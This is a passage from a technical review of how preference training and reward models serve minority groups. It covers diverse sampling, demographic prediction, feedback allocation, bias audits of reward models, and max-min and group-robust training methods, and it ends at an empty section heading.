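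The survey also does not show that *demographic* groups want different things. The spread of scores looked similar in all five countries, so knowing a person's country was little help in predicting which values they preferred for everyday requests. The people whom current models fit badly hold minority values, and they may be spread across every race and nationality.

Narrow candidate answers can hide such a minority completely. Suppose someone writes to a chatbot about a bereavement, and some users would like an answer that draws on their faith. Let $z(y)$ measure the religious content of answer $y$, and let a reward model score answers as $w\,z(y)$ plus other terms. Training only uses differences between scores, so $w$ enters the loss only through

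$$w\,\big(z(y_c) - z(y_r)\big).$$

If both answers are secular, this is zero for any value of $w$, so the data contain no information about the preference, no matter how many religious raters the developer recruits.

When Zhang and colleagues drew sets of four independent answers from a model, on average only 15 percent of the sets included a traditional answer and 30 percent included a survival-oriented one. Increasing the randomness of the model's word choice did not reliably help. Their remedy, negatively correlated sampling, makes each answer in a set less likely to resemble the others. They ask one model to write four answers at once "that represent diverse values". This raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60 percent and the share with a survival-oriented answer to 53 percent.

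They then tested whether a model could learn a preference from each kind of data. A GPT-4o judge played a rater who always favours one value, and later compared the tuned model's answers with the original's. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that Llama 3.3 70B won after DPO, where 50 means no change.

| Value to learn | One model, independent answers | PRISM's answers from 21 models | One model, negatively correlated answers |
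|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 50 | 53 | 82 |
| Survival | 58 | 60 | 85 |
| Secular-rational | 51 | 52 | 64 |
| Self-expression | 59 | 62 | 87 |

Using 21 models barely helped, because they tend to give similar answers. Even with the varied answers, steering by examples in the prompt remained weak for survival values, at 43 percent for a smaller Llama model and 53 percent for the larger one. The experiment involved no human raters, so it shows that a consistent preference becomes learnable, but not whether any real group would be happier with the result. The varied answers also depend on which values one model attributes to people, so they may leave out views that some people hold.

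Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. The annotators were not the survey respondents. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people compared answers to each of 2,582 shared prompts, so the dataset can show disagreement about the same answers. PRISM participants mostly wrote different prompts, so their ratings differ partly because they asked different things.

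### How much a demographic label predicts

If groups have distinct preferences, knowing someone's group should help predict their judgements. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics*, using 147,297 ratings of how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text was. The ratings came from 2,614 Americans, including the 104 from DICES. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B to predict each person's rating, with the same kind of scoring layer that reward models use. One version was given only the text. Others were also given the rater's age, gender, race and education, an arbitrary ID number, or both. The ID number let the model learn from that person's other ratings.

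For new texts rated by people the model had already seen, demographics improved the predictions a little, and the rater's ID number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID did not improve them substantially further. Demographics were almost useless for predicting the ratings of people the model had never seen.

The small gain for familiar raters came mostly from identifying individuals. It was concentrated among people whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test data, so the combination worked like an ID number. There was no consistent gain among people who shared a common profile. This is a concern for training on small groups. If a dataset has only one elderly Indigenous woman, a model may learn her personal taste and apply it to all elderly Indigenous women.

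Other evidence is more favourable to demographic labels. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographics predicted ratings better than IDs did. They also note that group differences seem largest when the text concerns the group itself, as when gay and transgender raters judge homophobic comments. Their own data cover only the US and four characteristics, and omit religion, politics and sexual orientation. Averaging over thousands of mostly unrelated texts could also hide a strong effect on the few that concern a particular minority.

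But even a striking group difference leaves most individual disagreement unexplained. In the lynching conversation, guessing the most common answer for all 48 Black and white raters would be right 52 percent of the time, and guessing the most common answer among raters of the same race would be right 67 percent of the time. Race accounts for about 11 percent of the variance in whether these raters called the reply unsafe, even though the researchers chose this example because the groups differed.

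Methods that give each group a single reward therefore repeat the pooling problem within each group. If 70 percent of Black raters object to a reply and 30 percent don't, tuning on a reward fitted to Black raters alone can almost eliminate the preference of the 30 percent. A max-min objective over group averages does not protect them, because it depends only on the average for the whole group.

Learning from each person's own ratings avoids this but requires past ratings from every user. PRISM has a median of six conversations per person and Community Alignment has a median of 26, while a new user has none. Demographic labels can predict individuals badly and still be useful for checking results. Kirk and colleagues needed them to notice that all-white panels raised the average but left non-white people worse off.

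### Dividing a fixed feedback budget

Human judgements are expensive, so developers increasingly let AI models guess what people would prefer and ask real people about only some of the comparisons. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, study whom to ask. Each person $i$ has $M$ comparisons, and the AI's guess $\hat p_{ij}$ is its probability that the person prefers the first answer in comparison $j$. If $Y_{ij}$ is 1 when they really do and 0 otherwise, the quality of the person's data is

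$$U_i = 1 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j\ \text{not asked}} \mathbb{E}\big(\hat p_{ij} - Y_{ij}\big)^2.$$

Asking the person about a comparison removes its error. The developer spreads a fixed number of questions so as to maximise

$$J = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{(U_i + \varepsilon)^{\rho}}{\rho}, \qquad \rho \le 1,$$

with a logarithm in place of the fraction when $\rho = 0$. The weight $w_i$ gives priority to chosen people, $\varepsilon$ is a small positive constant, and a lower $\rho$ gives priority to whoever currently has the worst data. This is the same dial between the average and the worst-off as in Sorensen and colleagues' formula, with $\rho = 1 - \alpha$. Because $U_i$ measures accuracy on a common scale, the objective also avoids the arbitrary zero point that troubles max-min objectives over rewards.

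With equal weights and $\rho = 1$, the developer maximises average quality and asks every question where the AI's expected error is largest. Ding and colleagues prove that this can leave a group below a minimum standard even when the budget could have met that standard for everyone. For example, suppose 100 people have ten comparisons each and the budget is 100 questions. For the ten people in a small group, the AI's error is 0.2 on every comparison. For the other 90 people, it is 0.5 on 100 comparisons and 0.1 on the remaining 800.

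Before any questions are asked, data quality is 0.80 for the small group and about 0.86 for the large one. If the questions are chosen to maximise average quality, all 100 go to the large group's worst comparisons. This raises the average from 0.85 to 0.90 but leaves the small group at 0.80. Giving the small group 40 questions would have raised both groups to at least 0.88, with an average of about 0.89.

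They also prove that if any allocation meets such minimums, suitable weights can make one optimal. But in this example the weights must be exact. If members of the small group count 2.5 times as much as others, all the useful questions are equally valuable and the 40/60 split is one of many optimal ones. If they count slightly more, the small group gets the entire budget and the large group misses the standard. A lower $\rho$ makes the change gradual, since each answered question reduces the priority of that person's next one.

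In the experiments, the people were mostly synthetic personas with synthetic preferences, and the priority group was a random tenth of them. With a budget covering 20 percent of comparisons, the method produced better data than random questioning for the average persona, the worst-off tenth and the priority group. Doubling the priority group's weight at $\rho = 1$ directed more than a third of the questions to that group and raised its data quality by 9 to 10 percentage points. Doubling the weight at $\rho = -5$ raised the group's data quality by about 4 points and lowered the average persona's by at most 0.2 points.

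Changing the priorities had little effect on the trained models. In the two collections where Ding and colleagues compared four priority settings, each measure of how well the tuned model predicted the personas' preferences varied by at most 0.13 points across the settings. Choosing questions by this method instead of at random improved the scores by at least 0.37 points. But a randomly chosen group has no distinctive preferences, so these experiments don't show whether priority would matter more for a real minority that disagrees with everyone else.

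The method could also overlook the people who most need to be asked. It cannot observe the AI's errors in advance, so it estimates them by comparing the AI's guess with those of other models. Suppose the AI gives a 10 percent chance to an answer that a person firmly prefers, so the true error is 0.81. If the other models also give it 10 percent, the estimated error is only 0.09, and the question goes to somebody else. Zhang and colleagues found that 21 models share the same default values, so this kind of agreement is a realistic danger.

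## Audits of reward models and of models trained the ordinary way

A method for serving several groups is an improvement only if it does better than ordinary pooled training. Most audits of this baseline test openly released reward models, because the leading companies keep theirs private. These audits show which answers a reward model would reinforce, but the finished assistant does not always give those answers.

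### Whose opinions reward models favour

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven open reward models on 493 questions from Pew surveys of American opinion. Each model scored every possible answer to a question. Elle converted the scores to percentages, with each answer's share proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its score, and compared these percentages with each demographic group's answers. The match between the two is measured from 0, the greatest possible difference, to 1, identical distributions.

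How closely a reward model matched a group's opinions depended more on the model than on the group. On the PRISM data, one model's match with the participants as a whole was 0.93 and another's was 0.73. But the groups ranked in a similar order across models, with an average correlation of 0.67 in the Pew data, where 1 is an identical order and 0 is no relationship. People from the American South with less formal education ranked near the top, and people earning under $30,000 also ranked high. Some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked lower. The order of ethnic groups was much less consistent, with a correlation of 0.30, so the audit doesn't show that reward models in general match one ethnic group's opinions better than others'.

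Under this measure, a reward model with no preference can appear to agree with a group. Suppose one group splits 60 to 40 on a question with two answers, and another splits 95 to 5. A reward model that scores both answers equally gets a match of 0.90 with the first group and 0.55 with the second. Groups with extreme politics tend to be united in their answers, which may be why they rank low. The match also depends on the scale of a model's scores. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, found that the typical score difference between male and female versions of a sentence was 0.002 for one reward model and 27 for another. Elle's formula would turn the first difference into an even split and the second into near-unanimity.

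Elle also tried to correct the mismatch by steering, which meant adding a description of a group member to the prompt in one of three formats. This changed the match only slightly, and most models matched the target group better without the description. Of the five models tested for stereotyping, steering made two more likely to favour stereotyped text and one less likely, and barely changed the other two. Most of these results date from the third quarter of 2024, and Elle planned to repeat the tests on newer models.

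### Reward models and African American Language

The audit by Mire and colleagues measures unequal service more directly. Accuracy dropped by an average of 4 percentage points on African American Language, with drops ranging from 1 to 7 points across the 17 models. Some of the reversed judgements concern safety. When a user asked for help interpreting blood test results, one model scored a cautious referral to a doctor higher if the exchange was in mainstream English, but an enthusiastic offer to read the results higher if it was in the dialect. Another model scored a sympathetic answer about where to have a sick dog put down higher in mainstream English, but a flat refusal higher in the dialect.

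Mire and colleagues also found that all 17 models scored replies in mainstream English higher even when the prompt was in the dialect, by between 0.34 and 0.85 standard deviations. Training on these scores would therefore teach an assistant to answer the dialect's speakers in mainstream English. Some speakers may prefer that, so the lower accuracy is better evidence of harm.

Even the accuracy result has two weaknesses. First, the translation rules produce somewhat artificial text, which students who speak the dialect rated 3 out of 5 for naturalness in an earlier validation. One translated answer contains "uploat" for "upload", so some models may be reacting to odd spelling, which would fit the mixed results on texts that people wrote themselves. Second, the audit assumes that the better answer stays better after translation, and nobody asked the dialect's speakers which answers they preferred.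 The audit therefore shows that the models apply existing judgements less reliably in the dialect, but it doesn't measure how well those judgements suit the dialect's speakers.

A likely partial cause is that the preference datasets contain very little African American Language. Adding more could help, but Mire and colleagues warn that it would not remove racial associations learned in pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text.

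### Opposite stereotypes that cancel out

Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested 27 models for stereotyping: 16 dedicated reward models and 11 language models trained by DPO or a similar method. They used StereoSet, a collection of short contexts, each with three possible continuations. After "My professor is a Hispanic man", the stereotypical continuation is "He came here illegally", the anti-stereotypical one is "He is a legal citizen", and the third is an irrelevant sentence about a bruised knee. The test is crude, since even the anti-stereotypical continuation mentions the professor's immigration status.

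They studied five highly ranked reward models in detail. The table shows their results, converted to the percentage of pairs in which each model scored the anti-stereotypical sentence higher than the stereotypical one, so 50 means no preference.

| Reward model | All pairs | Race | Religion | Gender | Profession |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-8B | 49 | 57 | 60 | 36 | 42 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 46 | 54 | 54 | 33 | 39 |
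| INF-ORM-70B | 47 | 56 | 56 | 37 | 39 |
| InternLM2-7B | 59 | 67 | 67 | 48 | 52 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 45 | 50 | 58 | 36 | 40 |

Skywork-8B leans towards stereotypes about gender and occupation and against stereotypes about race and religion, and these biases offset each other, so it looks neutral overall. The religion figures are uncertain because they rest on only 78 pairs. Of the 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and none significantly preferred the opposite. On race, seven leaned towards stereotypes and seven leaned against them.

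Models that rank higher on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, tend to avoid racial stereotypes more (a rank correlation of 0.56 across 24 models). For gender stereotypes, there is no clear relationship. The correlation is −0.37, which could be due to chance ($p = 0.07$) and mostly reflects a difference between dedicated reward models and DPO-trained models, which have almost no gender preference. Among the 13 dedicated reward models with a benchmark score, the correlation is 0.18, which is also consistent with no relationship.

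The race correlation is stronger among dedicated reward models, at 0.73, but across all 24 models it disappears when Ghazaryan and Dönmez compare only models built from the same family of base models. The choice of base model therefore predicts stereotyping better than benchmark rank does.

Some reward models avoid stereotypes by preferring irrelevant sentences. InternLM2-7B scored the irrelevant sentence above the stereotypical one in 56 percent of pairs. OffsetBias-8B, which its developers had trained on data designed to remove biases, did so in 69 percent. Adding an instruction to continue the text mostly stopped InternLM2-7B from doing this, but its overall preference for anti-stereotypical sentences also fell, from 59 to 45 percent. The new wording did not change the direction of any measurable leaning the models had on gender, profession or race.

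ArmoRM-8B has the strongest gender stereotypes in the table but looks almost perfectly balanced on WinoGender, a test that changes only the pronoun in sentences about people at work. The two tests may measure different things, although Ghazaryan and Dönmez present the results as a conflict between tests of the same bias. WinoGender's balance scores compare how often a model prefers "she" and "he" overall, so a model that preferred "she" for every nurse and "he" for every engineer could get a perfect score if the test had equal numbers of each.

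Elle found a similar split. UltraRM did well on BBQ, a test with questions such as who planted a bomb when a Christian and a Muslim both fled the scene. The right answer is "unknown" unless the text gives enough information to tell. But on StereoSet, UltraRM consistently preferred stereotypical sentences for every group. Even on BBQ, it did worse on questions about disabled people than on those about some other groups. A single good score is therefore weak evidence that a reward model is safe for a particular minority.

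### Transgender and non-binary people

Standard tests of gender bias usually compare men with women. In *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) reviewed the public documentation of 15 leading models from around 2024, when GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus came out. The bias tests developers used covered men and women thoroughly but transgender and non-binary people hardly at all. The BBQ test includes transgender men and women, and Discrim-Eval has a "non-binary" category. Some developers documented no bias tests, and only the documentation for Claude models described testing preferences or rewards for bias. The review doesn't cover models from 2026.

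Ovalle and colleagues then compared Llama and Pythia models before and after tuning. Some had only DPO, some had only supervised tuning on example answers, and some had supervised tuning followed by DPO, which is the usual procedure. The preference data was meant to make the models helpful and harmless.

Each model continued 90,000 prompts in which a named person discloses a gender identity, such as "Alex is genderfluid and". An automatic classifier then labeled each text by whether it showed negative regard for the person. The table gives the percentage of negative texts for transgender and non-binary identities minus the percentage for men and women.

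| Model | Before tuning | Supervised tuning | DPO alone | Supervised tuning, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

Supervised tuning followed by DPO widened the gap in three of the four models and more than tripled it in Llama 13B. Supervised tuning added 8.4 of the 9.2 points in Llama 13B, and DPO added the other 0.8. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 7B, DPO after supervised tuning added about 3 points. DPO without supervised tuning narrowed the gap in both Pythia models and left it about the same in Llama 7B.

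Ovalle and colleagues suggest an explanation. Preference datasets include insults and other harmful material so that the model can learn to refuse it, and DPO trains the model on the contrast between a good reply and a bad one. Supervised tuning on the same data uses only the chosen replies, so the model has no worse reply to compare them with and may pick up hostile material that they repeat. Ovalle and colleagues did not test this explanation by changing the data.

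Negative regard is also broader than stereotyping. In one example, DPO turned a story about a "proud bigender person" into one about someone "living a lie" and afraid of being fired. "Living a lie" is demeaning, but the fear of being fired could belong to a sympathetic account of discrimination. Ovalle and colleagues examined continuations that had changed from neutral to strongly negative. Depending on the model, 4 to 32 percent of these were about social rejection and 11 to 27 percent were about hardship. Another 4 to 27 percent had become sexual, which is harder to defend as realism. A model that associates an identity mainly with misery is still stereotyping, but the table probably overstates how much of the text is contemptuous.

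Their second test directly measured what DPO changed. They filled templates such as "[Group] people are unfit for professional work" with a transgender or non-binary identity and with a binary one, making 15,600 pairs. They compared each sentence's probability before and after DPO to see which version DPO had favoured. If DPO had treated the groups alike, it would have favoured the transgender or non-binary version in about half the pairs. In the models that had supervised tuning first, it did so in 51 percent of pairs for Pythia 2.8B, 61 percent for Pythia 6.9B, 78 percent for Llama 7B and 92 percent for Llama 13B.

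In three of these models, DPO made insults about transgender and non-binary people more likely relative to the same insults about men and women. It may have raised their likelihood more or only lowered it less. The result is harder to interpret because the prompt asked which statement was "more likely". A model could have learned that people often say such things about transgender people without becoming more likely to produce them unprompted.

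### Bias inherited from pretraining and bias added by tuning

In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) traced the stereotyping of occupations by gender from the pretraining text onwards. Women are a minority here only in the sense that they are disadvantaged. The researchers used OLMo 7B, a language model whose developers published its training data, and counted gendered words in texts about 220 occupations. In the pretraining data, only 28 of the occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones.

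They scored each occupation by how far its gendered words were from an even split between genders. On average, the dominant gender's share of these words was 75 percent in the pretraining data and 85 percent in the base model's writing. It fell to 71 percent after supervised tuning and was 75 percent after DPO. The base model had therefore exaggerated the bias in its data, and tuning removed some of the model's bias.

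The averages don't show that the bias changed direction. The base model under-represented women in most occupations, but the model tuned with DPO over-represented them. In construction, the dominant gender's share fell from 93 to 73 percent. In healthcare support it rose from 52 to 87 percent, almost certainly because the tuned model assumed that these workers were women. Tuning therefore weakened some stereotypes about men's jobs but strengthened one about women's. A plausible reason for the shift is that the chosen answers in the preference data were less skewed towards men than the rejected ones, which would push the model towards writing about women.

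The comparison between the base and tuned models is imperfect. Thaler and colleagues gave the base model unfinished sentences to complete and the tuned models questions to answer. They also discarded texts with no gendered words or with words for both genders. If tuning led a model to write "they" for most workers, the score would not reflect that improvement, because it would be based only on the remaining texts.

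Changing only the reward model gives firmer evidence, as Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) did for video generators in *From Preferences to Prejudice*. They tuned separate copies of one generator with three reward models, HPSv2.0, HPSv2.1 and PickScore. All three were made by training CLIP, a model that scores how well images match text, on people's choices between images. CLIP itself had almost no gender preference. HPSv2.0 favoured images of men by 0.60 standard deviations, and the other two slightly favoured women.

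The generator made videos of people doing 42 activities, such as baking or driving, from prompts that named an ethnicity but no gender. Before tuning, 90 percent of the videos showed men. Tuning with HPSv2.0 raised this share to 96 percent, while HPSv2.1 lowered it to 61 percent and PickScore to 69 percent. Cai and colleagues also built one reward model to favour men and another to favour women. Tuning with the first raised the share to 98 percent, and tuning with the second lowered it to 65 percent. So preference training can add to an inherited bias or remove much of it, depending on the reward model.

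The size of the change is harder to predict. The reward model built to favour women had a much stronger preference than HPSv2.1, yet it changed the generator's output slightly less. T2V-Turbo, a published generator tuned with HPSv2.1 and two other models, showed men *more* often than its untuned version did.

Ethnicity followed a different pattern. When the prompt mentioned only "a person", the untuned generator showed White people in 374 of 420 videos. The figure was 364 after tuning with HPSv2.0, 390 with HPSv2.1 and 371 with PickScore. These counts are calculated from the deviation scores that Cai and colleagues published, which are consistent only if the benchmark is an equal split among the groups that appeared at least once. The scores show a large drop in White dominance after tuning with HPSv2.0, mostly because fewer groups appeared, which changed the benchmark.

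Black people appeared in five of the untuned generator's videos and East Asian people in seven. After tuning with either HPS model, neither group appeared at all. After tuning with PickScore, Black people appeared in eight videos and East Asian people in two. None of the three reward models strongly favoured White people, so the generator's tendency to show White people by default must have come mainly from its earlier training. Tuning with these rewards did little to change that tendency, so a reward model that is roughly neutral about race may be too weak to correct a strong existing bias.

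Video generators differ from chat assistants in many ways. Automatic classifiers labeled gender and ethnicity in the videos, and people who checked 400 videos mostly agreed with the labels, though less on ethnicity than on gender.

### Acceptable answers with stereotyped processing

Tuning can also remove a stereotype from a model's answers without removing the underlying association. Psychologists measure such associations in people with the Implicit Association Test, which compares how quickly someone sorts words when the pairings fit a stereotype and when they don't. *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) adapts the test to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. It counts the tokens (words and word fragments) a model produces while reasoning, rather than timing it.

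OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 used more tokens when a pairing went against a common association. In the May 2025 revision of the paper, Lee reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the opposite on the race and gender tests, apparently because sensitive material triggered its safety training. An unusual pairing might take more tokens simply because it was rarer in the training text. Extra reasoning also harms nobody by itself, so the result matters only if the same associations affect what a model decides.

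*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that all ten models tested had implicit biases in every category, with the strongest for race and socioeconomic status. Models with stronger biases also made more discriminatory choices in simulated medical decisions. Asking the models to reason step by step did not significantly reduce the biases.

*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that letting a model reason before it answered reduced its implicit bias by up to 91 percent in some settings, though the effect varied with the type of model and the kind of bias. Reasoning is therefore an unreliable remedy for the implicit bias that preference training leaves behind, and a developer would have to test it separately for each minority.

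## Experiments with simulated majorities and minorities

An experiment can change a group's share of the feedback and keep everything else fixed, which shows how much of the group's poor service comes from its small share. Audits of finished models can't show this because the models differ in many other ways too. An experiment with real people would need a great many ratings from every group, so researchers often simulate the raters, for example by telling a language model what to prefer. They can then make any group a majority or a minority by choosing how many of its judgements to include.

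### Training for the worst-served cluster

Chakraborty and colleagues, who proved the impossibility theorem about pooled rewards, also built a method called MaxMin-RLHF (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). It starts by sorting raters into clusters. The developer chooses the number of clusters and needs to know which judgements came from the same person, but not who belongs to which group. Starting with one reward model per cluster, the algorithm repeats two steps until the clusters stop changing:

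1. Assign each rater to the reward model that makes that person's choices most probable. If $C_h$ is the set of comparisons that rater $h$ made, the assigned cluster is
$$u(h) = \arg\max_u \prod_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\,\in\, C_h} \sigma\big(r_u(x,y_c) - r_u(x,y_r)\big).$$
2. Refit each reward model to the choices of the raters now assigned to it.

Small differences in probability compound over several comparisons. If one reward model gives each of a rater's five choices a probability of 0.6 and another gives each 0.4, the five choices together are about 7.6 times as likely under the first model.

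In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the algorithm scores the current model's answers under every cluster's reward before each update, then trains only on the reward of the lowest-scoring cluster. Once that cluster catches up and another becomes the lowest, training switches to the new cluster's reward. This assumes that the clusters' rewards share a scale, which comparisons alone cannot guarantee.

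The clusters contain people who make similar choices, whatever their race or religion. Since Sorensen found that clusters based on values predict judgements much better than demographic groups do, real clusters would probably cut across demographic lines. A racial minority spread across several clusters would have no protection as a group.

The simplest test used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. Eighty percent of the simulated judgements favoured the more positive of two reviews, and 20 percent favoured the shorter. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy case because the majority was indifferent to length and the minority to sentiment, so a short, positive review suited both groups, whereas no answer can suit two groups that want opposite things.

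For a larger test, Chakraborty and colleagues tuned Tulu2-7B, an open-weight model, and used GPT-4 to simulate the raters. They set up three pairs of groups with opposing preferences: answers a primary-school pupil could follow or answers only a PhD student could, brief or thorough answers, and friendly or unfriendly answers. Each group had 40 raters, 30 for training and 10 for testing. The clustering algorithm had sorted every rater into the correct group after four rounds.

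They first measured how skewed data affects a single reward model. The table shows the percentage of test comparisons in which the model scored the preferred answer higher, so random guessing would give about 50%.

| School-level to PhD-level raters | School-level group | PhD-level group | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8 | 70.4 | 68.6 |
| 2:1 | 72.8 | 48.8 | 60.8 |
| 6:1 | 72.4 | 45.2 | 58.8 |
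| 10:1 | 71.6 | 42.0 | 56.8 |

About three-quarters of the PhD-level group's loss had already happened at 2:1. A developer could easily miss the loss, because on a test set with the same 10:1 mix as the training data, overall accuracy would be 68.9 percent, slightly higher than with balanced data. The last column doesn't show this increase because it counts both groups equally.

Chakraborty and colleagues then finished the tuning and asked GPT-4 to compare each tuned model's answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B. The table shows how often the tuned model won by each group's standard. In the skewed runs, the PhD-level, thorough and unfriendly groups were the minorities.

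| Training | School-level | PhD-level | Brief | Thorough | Friendly | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 57.8 | 44.0 | 55.6 | 51.7 | 55.6 | 48.9 |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 54.8 | 48.0 | 52.1 | 49.4 | 58.1 | 46.7 |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

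Averaged over the three minorities, MaxMin-RLHF won 57.2 percent of the time and the single reward trained on 10:1 data won 45.4 percent. This 12-point lead is misleading because MaxMin-RLHF appears to have been trained on balanced data. Its 60 training raters were split evenly between the two groups, and the results include no version trained on skewed data. The fair comparison is with the single reward trained on 1:1 data, which won 52.9 percent of the time. By that comparison, MaxMin-RLHF leads by about 4 points for these three groups and 1.4 points for the other three.

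A 4-point lead could easily be due to chance. Each win rate comes from only 50 prompts, so its typical error is about 7 points, and averaging over three groups only reduces this to about 4. Balancing the data alone accounts for nearly two-thirds of the 12 points. The experiment is good evidence that skewed data harms a small group under pooling, but weak evidence that a max-min objective does better than pooling once the data are balanced.

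GPT-4 was also both rater and judge, so a win in the PhD-level column means that the answer fitted GPT-4's idea of what suits a PhD student, whether or not real PhD students would agree.

### Adjusting each group's weight during training

Balancing the data is simpler than a max-min objective, but it assumes that a group does badly only because it is small. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, dropped that assumption. Their method, group-robust preference optimization, needs to know each rater's group, and it adds the group's name or number to the prompt. If $L_g(\pi)$ is the average DPO loss of model $\pi$ on the comparisons from group $g$, the objective is

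$$\min_\pi \;\max_{\alpha}\; \sum_{g} \alpha_g\, L_g(\pi), \qquad \alpha_g \ge 0,\quad \sum_g \alpha_g = 1.$$

For any given model, the sum is largest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss, so the model has to improve for that group. In practice the weights change gradually. Let $N_g$ be the number of comparisons from group $g$ and $N$ the total. Each update has three steps:

1. Draw a comparison at random from the whole dataset, note its group $g$, and compute the model's loss $\ell$ on it.
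2. Multiply $\alpha_g$ by $\exp(\eta N \ell / N_g)$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to one.
3. Adjust the model to reduce the loss on this comparison, with the size of the adjustment multiplied by $N\alpha_g/N_g$.

The factor $N/N_g$ compensates for a small group's comparisons coming up less often, so the weights depend on each group's accumulated loss and not on its size. If two groups start with equal weights and have steady losses of 0.9 and 0.5, ten updates with a step size of 0.5 would typically shift the weights to about 88 and 12 percent.

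The obvious alternative to the robust method is to weight each comparison by the inverse of its group's size, so that all groups count equally. Ramesh and colleagues compared the two methods on artificial data, using a small linear model, 300 comparisons and 20 repetitions. When the groups differed only in size, split 80 to 20, inverse-size weighting did nearly as well as the robust method. When the groups were equally large but one group's comparisons were harder to learn, inverse-size weighting had no effect, while the robust method lowered the loss of the worst-served group. The robust method's advantage was clearest when the groups differed in both size and difficulty.

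Ramesh and colleagues also applied their method to identity preference optimization, a relative of DPO that uses a squared loss to reduce overfitting. In some of the artificial tests, this version had a lower loss for the worst group than ordinary identity preference optimization, but it picked worse answers for the worst-served group.

### The test on survey answers from five countries

To test with real opinions, Ramesh and colleagues used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the percentage of people in each country who chose each answer. They tuned Gemma-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, on 572 questions from Nigeria, 570 from Egypt, 376 from India, 309 from China and 712 from Japan. In every prompt, they named the country and asked for the best response. For training, they paired the country's most popular answer with another option chosen at random.

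The robust version of identity preference optimization had lower loss and higher accuracy than the ordinary version for the worst-served country, and it narrowed the gap in loss between the best- and worst-served countries. Ramesh and colleagues plot these results, averaged over five runs, but give no numbers in the text, so the size of the improvement is hard to state precisely.

The weights rose for the second and fifth groups, which the model already handled worst before preference training. If the numbering follows the order the paper lists the countries in, these are Egypt and Japan. Japan supplied the most data and China the least, yet the model served China better than it served some other countries. Weighting groups inversely to their amount of data would therefore have reduced Japan's influence and worsened the model's performance for Japan. This is the paper's strongest argument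 for weighting by loss instead of size, although the survey test did not include inverse-size weighting as a comparison.

The test has limited relevance to minorities. If 40 percent of Nigerians chose one answer and 35 percent another, the training data record only that the first answer is better. A religious or regional minority within Nigeria therefore disappears from the data before training starts. The test sets are also small, with a tenth of each country's questions (about 31 for China and 71 for Japan).

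Naming the country in the prompt also makes the problem easier, because the model can give each country a different answer. Ramesh and colleagues prove that, when the prompt names the group, the ideal solution to the max-min version of reinforcement learning is each group's own ideal model. The groups then compete only for the model's limited capacity and training time. MaxMin-RLHF addresses the harder problem of finding a single answer for people who disagree.

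### When a high loss reflects disagreement within a group

A group's loss can be high because the model has learned its preferences badly, or because its members disagree with each other. Even a perfect model can't predict individual choices in a divided group. If a group prefers answer A with probability $q$, the lowest average loss that any model can reach is

$$-q\log q-(1-q)\log(1-q).$$

This minimum is about 0.20 for a group that prefers A 95 percent of the time and 0.67 for a group that prefers A 60 percent of the time. Suppose a model predicts the second group's 60 percent rate exactly but gives the first group only a 55.5 percent chance of preferring A. The first group's loss is then 0.60 and the second's is 0.67. A max-min objective would give more weight to the second group, whose loss cannot fall any further, and less to the first, whose clear preference the model has barely learned.

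*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) presents a similar lemma for MaxMin-RLHF, which states that the group with the lowest reward is always the one whose ideal model gives the most varied answers. That can't be true for every set of rewards, because which group scores lowest depends on where the arbitrary zero points are set. The lemma does tend to hold for some choices of zero point, as in the earlier example where a group that barely had a preference looked badly served.

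One remedy is to compare each group's loss with the loss of a model trained for that group alone. In the example, the first group would then have an avoidable loss of 0.40 and the second would have none. But this requires a separate model for each group, and a small group may not have enough data to train a good one.

Ramesh and colleagues offer a partial safeguard, which they propose for a different reason, namely that concentrating on the worst-served group can lower average performance. They replace each group's weight with

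$$(1-\chi)\,\mu_g+\chi\,\alpha_g,$$

where $\mu_g$ is a fixed weight and $\chi$ runs from 0 (a fixed average) to 1 (only the worst-served group). With five groups, equal fixed weights and $\chi=0.5$, every group keeps at least 10 percent of the total weight however divided another group may be. The developer has to choose $\chi$, and Ramesh and colleagues leave open how to do so. They also say that their method offers no significant advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are about equally hard to learn.

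### Borrowing strength for very small groups

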